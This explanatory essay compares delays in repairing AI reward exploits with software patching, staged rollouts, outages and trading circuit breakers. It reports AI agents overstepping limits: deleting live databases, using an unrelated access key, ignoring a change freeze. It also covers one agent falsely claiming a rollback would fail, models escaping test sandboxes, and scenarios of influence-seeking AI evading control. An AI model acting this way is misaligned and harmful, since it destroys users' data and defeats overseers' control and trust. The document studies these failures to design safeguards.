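In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 partner organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview so they could repair important software before attackers had similar models. Within about a month, the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws they rated high or critical in severity. Several said they were finding flaws more than ten times as fast as before.

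Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and which often depend on volunteers. The table compares the counts from 22 May with those from about five months after the launch. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) and *Project Glasswing* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026) give the May figures for reports and fixes, and *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) gives the later ones.

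| | 22 May 2026 | About five months after launch |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected flaws found | 23,019 | 26,153 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | about 2,545 |
| Fixed | 97 | 202 or 421 |

Anthropic's list of individual flaws shows 202 fixes, but its dashboard gives a total of 421, and Garrity could not reconcile the two. The backlog grew by either count, from about 1,500 reports waiting for a fix in May to between about 1,900 and 2,100 at the later date. The later figures exclude fixes, duplicates and 245 withdrawn reports.

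In May, Anthropic attributed the low number of fixes partly to the 90-day disclosure period, which had only just begun for many reports. By the later count, that period had ended or nearly ended for all 1,596 May reports. Even if all 421 fixes were for those reports, maintainers had fixed only about a quarter of them.

Anthropic attributes the delay to the people who have to check, report and patch each flaw. High-severity and critical flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* says that backlogs of reports have forced programmes that reward people for finding flaws to close, including one at cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data. Delay also wastes the discoverer's work. Garrity found that 18 flaws had been patched before Anthropic reported them.

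Not every suspected flaw is real or serious. Of the 1,752 suspected flaws that the model rated high or critical and that experts had checked by May, 91% were real and 62% deserved a high or critical rating. Among later cases that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3%. At cURL, one of five reported flaws was real, one was an ordinary bug and three were false alarms. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Schneier found the low number of patches odd and objected that Anthropic had not released enough detail for outsiders to check.

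Repair goes much faster when the people who find a flaw also own the code. Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in Firefox 150. Businesses that used another Anthropic model on their own programs patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. AI has made flaws easier to find, and the delay has moved to wherever people still have to approve or write the fix.

There is less evidence about attackers. The UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of its simulated multi-step cyberattacks, so the ability exists. Kutscher found malware that consulted language models during attacks in 2025, but did not consider that year's breaches a direct result of AI. Verizon (2026) makes the stronger claim that attackers' use of AI is shrinking the time defenders have from months to hours. Kutscher's and Verizon's data both end before Mythos Preview appeared.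 The published averages therefore show that defenders were already losing many races before such models existed, but not how much faster attackers have become since.

### How well the comparison fits proxies

Software patching is a good guide to what happens when repairs wait in a queue. A developer that repairs its own training environments has an advantage over volunteer software maintainers, who can't stop strangers from finding new vulnerabilities. The developer controls both the code and the rate at which new work arrives, so it can halt new environments for a month, as Anthropic did.

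The patching data are little help in estimating how fast a proxy exploit spreads. Time-to-exploit ends at the first attack, which is where correction lag begins, and none of these averages measures the spread that follows. A developer can't use a mean of −7 days to predict whether an exploit in a training run will take 50 steps or 500 to become common.

Unlike training algorithms, attackers are hostile, so they hide their work and choose targets that will hurt the owner or pay well. They also have limited time and ignore most flaws. Developers can log every attempt a model makes during training, but training can reinforce the use of a loophole that an attacker would find unprofitable or too much trouble. Developers therefore can't count on 99% of loopholes going unused, although models do stop using some rare ones.

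A software patch has to reach millions of separately owned machines, which explains much of the delay in patching the last of them. A repair to a training environment takes effect throughout the run at once, and OpenAI took about a day to return ChatGPT's users to the earlier version of GPT-4o. For AI systems that run on the developer's own computers, the year-long wait for the last 9% of machines should mostly disappear. It could return for models that people download, since the developer can't make them replace their copies. Central control also means that a faulty model can reach every user within days, whereas a single software flaw seldom affects everyone because people use different software.

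Software patches are more durable than repairs to a model's behaviour. A patched program doesn't tend to recreate its old flaw, though a programmer may accidentally reintroduce it. A trained model can keep its understanding of an exploit after the reward has changed, as Beigi and colleagues' coding model did. The next model may also learn the exploit if its training data or rewards still contain the cause, as happened with ChatGPT's goblins. The nearest equivalent in software is an intruder who got in before the patch. BRICKSTORM can survive reboots and standard clean-up, so closing the original hole doesn't remove it.

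Software flaws are also easier to define. If an outsider can read a private file without permission, the program has broken a rule, and an engineer can show this by repeating the attack, which should fail after the patch. Maintainers and researchers may disagree about severity, but they can usually agree on what the program did. Some proxy exploits, such as editing a test file, are just as clear, but others have no sharp boundary. No test can settle exactly when encouragement becomes flattery, or when a clarifying question is a way of avoiding work, so a developer may not know whether a repair has removed the exploit or only changed its style. This is probably the most serious weakness of the comparison, because it leaves the repair without a definite end.

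### Why software stayed usable

People kept using software even when attackers regularly arrived before the patch, but the delays were not harmless. Verizon found that 31% of breaches began with an attack on a software flaw, and in 2025 this became the most common way in for the first time in the study's 19 years. Computers remained useful despite late patches for several reasons.

Attackers used less than 1% of new flaws, and a company that knows which ones they are using can repair those first. In 2025, owners fixed about 12% of the cases in Qualys' data before CISA had listed the flaw. Setting priorities this way helps less in training, where the optimizer tries whatever the environment allows. It works better for deployed systems, since developers can fix exploits that cause serious harm before minor quirks such as a model's fondness for goblins.

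Software also has layers of protection that don't depend on the patch. A firewall may block the route to a flaw, and a separate network may keep an intruder away from important data. Operating systems place parts of a program at unpredictable memory addresses, which makes many flaws harder to use. Mandiant compared two flaws from 2023 that both had public exploit code. Attackers soon used the simpler flaw, which was in a payment plug-in for websites. They took much longer to use the other, in Fortinet's security equipment, which required them to get past several such protections. Protections that don't depend on the repair also work well for AI agents. A model that has learned to delete records to raise its score can do little damage if it has no permission to delete them, even if nobody has repaired the reward.

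Automatic updates also work for models, and are easier to deliver than in most software because a single company often controls every copy of a model. But they shorten only the last stage, installation. In the Follina case, instant installation would not have prevented the 12,000 exposure-days before disclosure. Similarly, an unnoticed proxy exploit continues no matter how fast the developer can release a new model.

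Finally, owners can often recover from a successful attack. In Verizon's data, 69% of ransomware victims did not pay the attackers who demanded money to restore their files or keep them private. Mandiant's investigators now see such attackers delete the backups first, which forces the victim to pay or rebuild. Recovery from a proxy exploit can also depend on backups. A developer can restore an earlier version of a model in a day, but a customer's deleted records are lost unless someone kept a copy that the agent could not reach.

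## Limiting exposure while a repair is pending

Developers can reduce the harm from an exploit before they know how to repair it, or even that it exists. As a first approximation,

harm = s × h × T,

where s is the share of users who have the faulty version, h is the harm per day if everyone has it, and T is the number of days until the developers stop the release. Releasing a model to fewer people lowers s, restricting what it can do lowers h, and an automatic stop lowers T. Stopping a release can be much faster than repairing the proxy, as it was when OpenAI went back to an earlier GPT-4o.

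### Releasing in stages

In a staged rollout, a developer gives a new version to a small share of users first and widens the release only if checks pass. Suppose a product has a million users, and an exploit in its new version would harm 1,000 of them per day if every user had it. The table compares a full release with a staged rollout that spends a week each at 1%, 10% and 50% of users before reaching everyone.

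| Day the developers find the exploit and stop the release | Users harmed by a full release | Users harmed by a staged release |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3,000 | 30 |
| 30 | 30,000 | 13,270 |

Staging prevents 99% of the harm if the developers find the exploit on day 3, but only 56% if they find it on day 30. By day 30, everyone has had the new version for nine days, and those nine days account for about two-thirds of the harm that still occurs.

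These figures assume that staging doesn't delay discovery, but it often will. If the developers notice the exploit only after it has harmed 3,000 people, they notice it on day 3 of the full release and on about day 18 of the staged one. If they then need two days to stop the release, the full release harms another 2,000 people and the staged one another 1,000, so staging prevents only a fifth of the total harm. To find the exploit on day 3 of the staged release, the developers would have to recognize it from 30 cases, so they have to watch the first users much more closely than they could watch everyone.

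The first stage also has to be large enough for the failure to occur. If a failure affects a fraction q of users each day, a stage with n users has a 95% chance of producing at least one case within about 3/(qn) days. In the invented product, q is one in 1,000, so a 1% stage with 10,000 users should produce a case in about seven hours. If q were one in a million, reaching the same 95% chance would take about 300 days at 1%, 30 days at 10% and 6 days at 50%.

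When a stage of a rollout runs long enough to have a 95% chance of including a given failure at least once, the failure will happen three times on average, whatever the size of the stage. Staging therefore suits failures that a developer can tolerate a few times. If even one is too many, the developer has to prevent it another way.

A few cases can also go unnoticed among ordinary complaints. Suppose that 1% of users normally complain each week and that an exploit raises this to 1.1%. In a group of 10,000 users, chance typically moves the rate by about 0.1 percentage points, so the rise can't be distinguished from normal variation. In a group of 100,000, chance moves it by only about 0.03 points, so the rise is detectable.

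Each stage of a rollout has to last longer than the harm takes to appear. Suppose the exploit is bad financial advice, and the losses appear 20 days later. If each stage lasts a week, half of all users have the new version by the time the first losses appear, and 3,770 people have already received the advice. If the developers had kept the new version to 1% of users for those 20 days, only 200 people would have received it.

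Long holds in a staged rollout do harm when the release is itself a repair. If a repair is held for a day each at 1%, 10% and 50%, the old version does as much damage during those three days as it would in 2.4 days of full exposure. With one-hour holds, the equivalent is 2.4 hours. Two large technology companies had exempted some of their updates from staging for the sake of speed.

### Updates that reached everyone at once

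CrowdStrike sells software that watches for attacks on its customers' computers. On 19 July 2024, it released an update that crashed Windows machines. The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million machines.

CrowdStrike already released new versions of its software in stages, first to its own staff and then to early adopters, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. But the faulty update contained only new attack patterns for the software to look for, and CrowdStrike sent these to everyone at once to respond quickly to new threats.

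According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the new type of pattern had 21 fields, but the software supplied only 20 values. In the company's tests and in four earlier releases, the 21st field accepted anything, so the software never looked for the missing value. The July update was the first to require a specific value there, so the success of the earlier releases was no evidence that this part was safe.

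A staged rollout would probably have caught the fault, because the machines crashed soon after they received the file. If 1% of the same machines had received it first, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. CrowdStrike now sends such updates to a small test group and then to successively larger groups. It waits after each step and rolls the update back if problems appear. Customers can also choose where and when to install the updates. The company announced these changes within weeks of the crash, before there could be any evidence of how well they work.

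Withdrawing the update did not restore machines that had already crashed. The number of Windows machines connected to CrowdStrike took ten days to return to about 99% of its earlier level.

Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many of the world's websites, had two large outages in late 2025. The first, on 18 November, started with a database change that doubled the size of a file the network uses to recognize bots (Cloudflare, 2025). The file exceeded a limit in the software that routes traffic, and the software failed.

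Cloudflare was making the database change gradually, but this did not limit the damage because it generated a new file every five minutes and sent it to the whole network. The network failed when the file came from an updated part of the database and recovered when it came from another part. This pattern made the fault harder to diagnose and led engineers to suspect an attack. An automated test had detected a problem three minutes after the first errors, but the engineers needed almost three more hours to find the cause and stop the files.

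The second outage, on 5 December, began with an urgent effort to protect customers from a flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. Engineers made the main change gradually, then noticed that an internal testing tool could not handle it (Cloudflare, 2025). They turned the tool off through a system that reaches every server within seconds. This kill switch had worked before, but nobody had used it on the kind of rule involved, and it triggered a bug that had gone unnoticed for years. Customers who accounted for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic lost service for up to 25 minutes.

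Cloudflare (2026) acknowledges that it had long released software in stages, first to employees and then to free customers, but had not done the same with changes to settings. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* announces that most internal settings changes now go out in stages too, with automatic rollback. If a server can't read a new file, it keeps using the old one. Cloudflare also created emergency routes into 18 important services, because its security systems had kept engineers from the tools they needed during the outages. More than 200 people practised using these routes in April 2026.

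Cloudflare expects that a repeat of the November change would now affect only a small percentage of traffic. Better evidence comes from an outage the company caused while doing this work. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) describes a new clean-up program that was supposed to remove only the blocks of internet addresses that customers no longer wanted. A bug made it start removing every customer-owned block. It worked through them gradually, and an engineer stopped it after 50 minutes, when about 1,100 of 4,306 blocks had gone offline. At that pace, it would have removed them all in a little over three hours. Restoring the last ones took more than four hours, partly because the program had also deleted some customers' settings.

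The Pragmatic Engineer's *Cloudflare’s latest outage proves dangers of global configuration changes (again)* argues that staging every configuration change takes a lot of work and slows development, so it makes little sense for smaller companies.

### Knight Capital's unconnected limit

Some failures do most of their damage before anyone can find the cause. On 1 August 2012, a program at the American stock broker Knight Capital turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight lost over $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

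Knight had installed new code in stages, but a technician missed one of eight servers. That server still had an old program that Knight had stopped using in 2003 and that, after a later change, could no longer detect when an order was complete. The installation began on 27 July, but doing it in stages could not reveal the problem because the orders that activated the old program didn't arrive until 1 August.

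From 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent 97 emails that mentioned the error. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and its staff generally didn't read them. When the market opened at 9:30, the unwanted shares began to collect in an account with a $2 million limit, but that limit wasn't connected to the system that sent orders. Knight ended up with positions worth about $6.65 billion, which would have passed the limit in less than a second if they grew at a steady pace.

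Senior staff saw the positions growing, but their monitoring tool didn't display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. Engineers then tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it had been installed correctly, which activated the old program on those servers too.

An automatic limit works even if nobody understands the fault, and losses can't exceed it no matter how long the diagnosis takes. Engineers use the term "blast radius" for the most damage one failure can do before it stops. The table gives the times for all five failures, counted from the start of the damage.

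| Failure | First warning | Damage stops spreading | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | Unknown | 78 minutes | About 99% after ten days |
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | 3 minutes | 2 hours 56 minutes | 5 hours 38 minutes |
| Cloudflare, December 2025 | 3 minutes | 25 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Cloudflare, February 2026 | 17 minutes | 50 minutes | 5 hours 7 minutes |
| Knight Capital, August 2012 | 89 minutes before trading opened | 45 minutes | The loss was permanent |

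In the Cloudflare cases, the damage lasted longer after the first warning than before it. An automatic response to the warning would therefore have helped more than faster detection.

### Trading halts on stock exchanges

A circuit breaker is a rule that automatically halts activity when a measured quantity crosses a limit. US stock exchanges adopted theirs in 1988, after the crash of October 1987. According to the government guide *Stock market circuit breakers*, all trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13%. These two halts don't apply from 3:25 p.m. A fall of 20% at any time ends trading for the day. Trading in a single stock also pauses for five minutes if its price stays for 15 seconds at the edge of a band around its average over the last five minutes.

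The market-wide breaker tripped once between 1988 and the start of 2020, then four times in March 2020 as COVID-19 spread. On 16 March, it tripped one second after the market opened. In a filing in the Federal Register (2021), the New York Stock Exchange concluded that the halts calmed the market and did no harm. Prices swung less after trading resumed, and every stock in the index reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. But this is weak evidence that the halts were the cause, since markets often calm after a sudden fall anyway. The index also closed below the level that had triggered the halt on three of the four days.

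The prospect of a trading halt may speed up the fall that triggers it. Traders who fear being unable to sell during a halt have a reason to sell before it, which pushes the price closer to the threshold. Researchers call this the magnet effect. *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, by Vereckey, reports that the finance professor Chen and three co-authors built a model that predicts this effect, then examined trades in S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020. As the market approached a threshold, prices swung more, further falls became more likely and trading volume rose. This pattern fits the model, but big falls also tend to be turbulent when no halt is near.

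Other studies found no rush to sell. *Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers* (Clapham, 2018) examined 3,271 short interruptions on two European exchanges and found that trading slowed as prices neared the trigger. The World Federation of Exchanges, in *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility*, reports that traders also held back before the American halts of March 2020, though the federation represents the exchanges that run such halts. Whether traders rush to sell may depend on how long they expect to be unable to trade, which would explain why they did not do so before short interruptions.

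China fared worse with the breaker it introduced in January 2016, which had a first threshold of 5%. It closed the market on two of its first four days, the second time within half an hour of the opening, and the regulator suspended the breaker. Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016) reports that analysts considered the trigger levels too low and too close together. Chen recommends setting thresholds in proportion to a market's normal swings and looking for direct signs that trading has broken down, instead of relying on the price alone.

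The magnet effect requires traders who know the threshold and lose something if they act too late. An AI agent that can see its remaining budget might also hurry to act before the budget runs out, but we can't tell from stock market evidence whether it would.

### False alarms and the choice of threshold

A low threshold stops more harm but also interrupts more harmless activity. Let P be the probability that an action is dangerous, H the harm if it goes ahead and is dangerous, and C the cost of stopping it if it is harmless. Letting the action go ahead costs PH on average, and stopping it costs (1 − P)C. Stopping is therefore better if

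P > C/(C + H).

If a wrongly stopped task costs $5 and a dangerous action costs $50,000, the system should stop any action with more than about a 0.01% chance of being dangerous. Nearly all the actions it stops may be harmless. Suppose agents take a million actions a day, of which 10 are dangerous, and a classifier catches 95% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. The classifier stops about 1,000 harmless actions and 9 or 10 dangerous ones each day. The false alarms cost about $5,000, but the classifier prevents about $475,000 of harm.

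If a person had to spend five minutes examining each alarm, however, the day's alarms would take 84 hours to review, and tired reviewers would start to dismiss them. The developers could keep the low threshold for automatic blocking and use a higher one to decide which cases a person must examine immediately.

Frequent checks also produce false alarms. Suppose an automatic rollback system checks 20 independent measures every ten minutes and reverts a release if any of them is more than three standard deviations worse than normal. If the measures follow a normal distribution, chance alone will cause about four rollbacks a day. Raising the threshold to four standard deviations reduces this to about one every 11 days, but the system will miss smaller problems.

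Cloudflare tests its rollback system's thresholds by replaying measurements from earlier incidents to see how long the system would have taken to react (Brahmbhatt, Deems and colleagues, *Scaling with safety*). One example is a rule that errors should make up less than 0.1% of responses. The replays help developers choose between thresholds, but only for the kinds of failure they have already had.

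### Containing models and agents

A developer can treat a restricted release, such as that of Claude Mythos Preview to Anthropic's Glasswing partners, as the first stage of a rollout. Restriction gives people time to make repairs, but its value depends on how they use that time. Maintainers had still not fixed most of the reported flaws about five months later. Access can also leak, as it did through the contractors' misused key. The benefit of restriction is hard to measure because nobody can observe how many attacks an immediate full release would have caused.

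Restricting who can use a model does not limit which systems the model can reach. When Anthropic's models broke into real systems in 2026, they were running in tests without their usual safeguards against hacking. Anthropic concluded that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It now asks outside testers to block internet access by default, confirm before each test that the block works, and keep access keys outside the environment. Testers should also ask the model to try to escape, under close supervision, before the real tests begin.

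Permission limits work even against an exploit that nobody has discovered. Anthropic's computing clusters now block all outgoing traffic by default, and fewer people and automated accounts have permanent access to customer data. The company searched its recent internal tests and found no case of a model breaking out of its sandbox, an isolated test environment, to reach forbidden outside resources. Models had exploited various mistakes in the sandboxes' settings but had not compromised any outside system. This is encouraging, although automated monitors did the search and could have missed cases. OpenAI has disclosed that its models escaped a sealed sandbox through a previously unknown flaw.

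A spending limit for each agent is not enough if many agents can fail together. If a company lets each of 1,000 agents spend $500 a day and they all share an exploit, they can lose $500,000 in a day without any of them exceeding its limit. A limit of $20,000 on the total would prevent this, but only if it counts purchases still in progress. Otherwise, all the agents could read a total of $19,900, each place a $100 order at the same moment, and together spend another $100,000. Knight's position limits had the same gap, because they ignored outstanding orders. The case for spending limits rests mainly on such arithmetic and on failures like Knight's, which are weaker evidence than a trial with real agents would be.

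Anthropic's new classifier acts as a circuit breaker for single tasks. It checks whether a model is aggressively probing a test environment, trying to escape from it or unexpectedly getting internet access. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. That person can investigate after the task has stopped, whereas Knight's staff had to investigate while the losses grew.

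Live monitors of this kind reliably caught the behaviour when Anthropic tried them on its three main incidents. But Anthropic built the monitors in response to those incidents, so the trials are weak evidence about how well they would catch new kinds of escape. The announcement of the classifier doesn't include miss or false-alarm rates. A false alarm in a test requires little more than repeating the run, so Anthropic can set a low threshold there. In a customer's work, though, wrongly ending a task could leave a file half-edited or a payment incomplete.

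### When containment fails

The formula for harm assumes that damage is proportional to the share of users exposed, which is wrong if the first users' agents can affect everyone else. In Vaid's networks of AI agents, the odds of cheating grew at a rate of about 0.41 per round. At that rate, an exploit that begins with 1% of agents would reach half of them in about 11 rounds if they could all read one another's work. A first stage therefore has to separate the agents as well as limit their number, though even a single agent can cause irreversible damage.

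Containment also assumes that some part of the system will keep working. Cloudflare's December outage left most of its traffic unaffected, partly because many customers were on a newer version of the routing software, written in a different programming language, which did not have the bug. Copies of one AI model don't provide this protection, because an exploit that works on one will usually work on the others. Layers of defence can also share a flaw. Three independent layers that each miss 5% of escapes would together miss about one in 8,000. If all three are monitors built on the same model and the same argument can fool them, they may together still miss 5%.

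A developer that has published a model's weights, the numbers that define it, can't end the exposure. The developer can release a repaired version, but people can keep using and sharing the old one. A staged release doesn't help much, since any recipient in the first stage can pass the weights on.

The checks used to decide whether to widen a release can depend on the same faulty proxy. For instance, an automatic rollout based on users' thumbs-up clicks would have widened the release of the flattering version of GPT-4o.

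Ordinary measures of technical health can have the same weakness. In Cloudflare's November outage, the newer routing software returned errors, while the older version kept running but gave every visitor a bot score of zero. Customers who used the score to block bots could have turned away many real people, and a rollback system that monitored only the error rate would not have detected the problem.

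## Harm that cannot be undone before the repair arrives

Some harm from an exploit stops when the repair takes effect. Once ChatGPT stops mentioning goblins, its users are no worse off than before it started. Other harm outlasts the repair, but somebody can make up for it later. If a billing agent overcharges customers, for example, the company can refund them. Some harm is permanent, such as the death of a patient after an AI system recommended the wrong dose.

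When harm to one victim is permanent, other people can usually still learn from it. A hospital, for example, can correct the system that harmed one patient before treating the next. The most serious harm also prevents any correction. A company may go bankrupt before it releases the repair or, in the extreme case, nobody may be left who can change the system or switch it off.

### Why an average can mislead

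An average over time is a fair summary of harm that ends when the proxy is repaired. If exploits spoil 2% of a system's work, the system does 98% of what it should, and months with less harm offset months with more.

Suppose another system works perfectly but has a 2% chance each year of a failure that ends it for good. The expected loss in the first year is again 2%. Over 30 years, the system with the steady fault does 29.4 years' worth of work, but the one that can fail permanently does only 22.3 on average, because a failure also prevents the work of every later year. About 55% of such systems would finish year 30 without failing, and anyone who looked only at those would find no harm.

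Small risks of this kind add up. Suppose that a developer has 20 exploits a year, that each stays open for 10 days, and that each open day brings a 1 in 10,000 chance of irreversible harm. That makes 200 open days a year. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one irreversible harm in n open days is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^n,

which is about 2% for one year and about 45% for the 6,000 open days in 30 years.

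| Exploits per year | Days each stays open | Risk in the first year | Risk over 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 2% | 45% |
| 20 | 5 | 1% | 26% |
| 20 at first, then 10% more each year | 10 | 2% | 96% |
| 20 at first, then 10% more each year | 5 | 1% | 81% |
| 20 | 10 at first, then 10% less each year | 2% | 17% |

If the number of exploits grows by 10% a year, it doubles in just over seven years, which cancels the benefit of halving the lag once. To hold the yearly risk at 2%, the developer would have to shorten the lag by about 9% every year, to 15 hours by year 30. The total risk would still reach 45% by then, and any constant yearly risk eventually adds up to near certainty. In the last row, the yearly risk shrinks fast enough that the total would never exceed about 18%, however long the system ran.

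Nobody knows the chance of irreversible harm for each day an exploit stays open, and a clean record is weak evidence that it is low. Suppose the chance is equally likely to be zero or 2 in 10,000. Ten years without irreversible harm would lower the probability of the higher figure only from 50% to 40%.

### Data deleted within seconds or minutes

AI agents have already destroyed live data before anyone could intervene. As far as anyone knows, they did this by mistake, not by exploiting a proxy, but an agent exploiting a proxy could do the same damage with the same access.

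In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing an agent from the coding company Replit and had ordered a freeze on all changes. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent still deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The claim that this took seconds comes from the agent's own apology, so it is not reliable. The agent also wrongly reported that a rollback would not work. According to Vanlightly's *Remediation*, Lemkin ran the rollback anyway and recovered the data. The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start guide had already described a rollback that covered the database.

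The timing is better documented for PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car rental businesses. The AI Incident Database dates its data loss to Friday, 24 April 2026. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the company's founder, Crane, writes that a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 ran into a login problem in a test environment. It found an access key in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume that held the live database and its backups. The deletion took nine seconds and a single command to Railway, the hosting company.

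Crane alerted Railway within 10 minutes, but more than 30 hours later Railway still couldn't say whether recovery was possible. PocketOS first restored a backup that was three months old. Its customers spent that Saturday serving people whose bookings had vanished. According to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026), Crane announced on 27 April that Railway had recovered the data, apparently in full. The copy probably came from the "disaster backups" that Railway keeps at another site. Railway's account of the incident, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, describes these backups but doesn't say outright that they were the source.

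In February 2026, an agent deleted the database of an online course platform, which held two and a half years of students' work. The platform's owner, Alexey Grigorev, describes the incident in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, written under the name alexeyondata. The deletion also removed the automatic backups. Amazon, which hosted the database, found a copy that Grigorev couldn't see and used it to restore the database 24 hours after the deletion.

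*Anatomy of a Catastrophe*, a blog post by The CyberSec Guru, is the clearest report of a permanent loss, though it seems to rely largely on the victim's account. On 19 July 2026, an agent at the Mythic Society, a heritage organization in Bengaluru, started deleting everything on the computer while trying to clear a cache. The deletion ran for about four minutes and destroyed roughly 15% of the society's archive, including the only photographs of some historic sites. Recovery software found the file names but no contents, because the solid-state drives had already erased the freed space.

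Four more cases are less well documented. NDTV's *I Nearly Had A Heart Attack* describes a venture capitalist who recovered more than 15,000 family photos through iCloud with help from Apple. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) reports that an agent destroyed a live database it had mistaken for a test one, and that backups saved only part of the data. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports a developer's claim that an agent deleted 48,218 working files in 103 seconds. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) reports that a law professor lost a syllabus and a year of lecture notes but recovered them from Dropbox.

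| Case | Time the deletion took | Recovered | Source of the recovered data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | "Seconds", by the agent's account | Yes | Replit's rollback |
| Family photos, February 2026 | Unknown | Yes | iCloud |
| Course platform, February 2026 | Unknown | Yes, after 24 hours | A copy visible only to Amazon |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | 9 seconds | Apparently in full, after about three days | Railway, probably its off-site backups |
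| Mythic Society, July 2026 | About 4 minutes | No, about 15% of the archive lost | None |
| Database mistaken for a test, July 2026 | Unknown | In part | Backups |
| Developer's working files, September 2026 | 103 seconds | Unknown | Unknown |
| Professor's notes, November 2026 | Unknown | Yes | Dropbox's version history |

Five of the eight victims apparently got everything back. In at least four of those cases, the surviving copy was somewhere the agent could not delete it.

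The table does not show how often agents destroy data. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by Cyera, a company that sells data security, counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage with no attacker involved. Some popular stories are also false. Priestley (2026), in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*, reports that the broadcaster TV4 denied a story that an agent had deleted its edited footage.

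No repair could have arrived within the nine seconds at PocketOS. The earlier calculation spreads the risk evenly over the days an exploit stays open, but an agent may do irreversible harm the first time it uses the exploit. If half of each exploit's risk falls on the first day, cutting the lag from 10 days to 5 lowers the yearly risk only from 2% to about 1.4%, and the 30-year risk from 45% to 35%.

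### The value of keeping an option open

Economists worked out in the 1970s how irreversibility should change a decision. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher (1974) considered whether to develop a wild area when nobody knows how much people will value it later. Development can't be undone, so only preserving the area leaves both choices open. Claude Henry (1974) reached a similar result in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*. A planner who replaces uncertain benefits with their averages will choose the irreversible action too often, even if they don't mind risk.

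Suppose that a developer can publish a model's weights now or wait a year. Publishing now brings $2 million in benefits during that year. After that, there is a 70% chance that the published model brings another $10 million and a 30% chance that it does $15 million of harm. Tests will show which within the year. In millions of dollars, publishing now is worth

2 + 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 15 = 4.5

on average. Waiting is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7, because the developer won't publish a model that turns out to be harmful.

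Without the tests, publishing a year later would be worth only $2.5 million. The chance to learn from the tests before choosing is therefore worth $4.5 million. Arrow and Fisher called this kind of value quasi-option value. Waiting is better as long as it costs less than $4.5 million in lost benefits, and here it costs $2 million.

Making an action reversible can be worth even more than delaying it. If the developer keeps the model on its own computers and can withdraw it, releasing it now is worth $9 million on average, because the developer gets the first $2 million and withdraws the model if the tests go badly.

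The case for waiting depends on people learning more in the meantime. If they can learn about a model's dangers only by using it, they learn nothing from a year's delay, and a small release that the developer can reverse is more valuable. Waiting can also do permanent harm, for instance to patients who die before a model helps find a treatment.

### The case that learning from failure breaks down

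In *Existential Risks*, Nick Bostrom (2002) defines an existential risk as one that would destroy intelligent life that originated on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. People usually deal with a new danger by seeing what happens, limiting the damage and learning from it. Bostrom argues that this approach can't work for existential risks, because there is no opportunity to learn from the error. That is true almost by definition, but people dispute whether AI could cause such a disaster without first causing smaller ones that people survive and understand.

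In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, John Wentworth worries about failures that people don't recognize. In one of his examples, an AI system designs a cheap fusion generator that anyone can build at home. It works as promised, and the plans spread around the world before anyone notices that the design is easy to turn into a bomb. No test had failed, because nobody had thought to ask whether the generator could be made into a weapon.

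Wentworth also argues that safety researchers should focus on cases where trial and error fails, since people will probably solve the other cases anyway. This is a reason to study such cases, but it doesn't show that they are likely.

*What Failure Looks Like* (Christiano, 2019) describes two disasters that develop gradually. In one, AI systems become very good at pursuing what people can measure, such as a fall in reported crime, and people slowly lose the ability to steer society towards anything else. In the other, some systems come to seek influence because doing so helps them perform well in training. They behave well while that is the best way to gain influence. Then a shock such as a war or a cyberattack sets off many failures at once, and people can't regain control.

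### The case for learning as AI spreads

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organizations need time to change how they work. They argue that a system has to perform reliably in less important jobs before anyone trusts it with a critical one, so a system that caused disasters by taking its instructions too literally would fail in those jobs and never gain much power. They recommend protections that work even when a model misbehaves, such as limited permissions, and policies that help society recover from failures nobody foresaw.

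The deletion cases are some evidence against the step about trust. PocketOS never decided to trust an agent with its live data; the agent found a key with far broader permissions than the company realized. Grigorev did hand over control, and later admitted relying on the agent too much. Both examples come from small operations, though, and a power station or a hospital would presumably be more careful.

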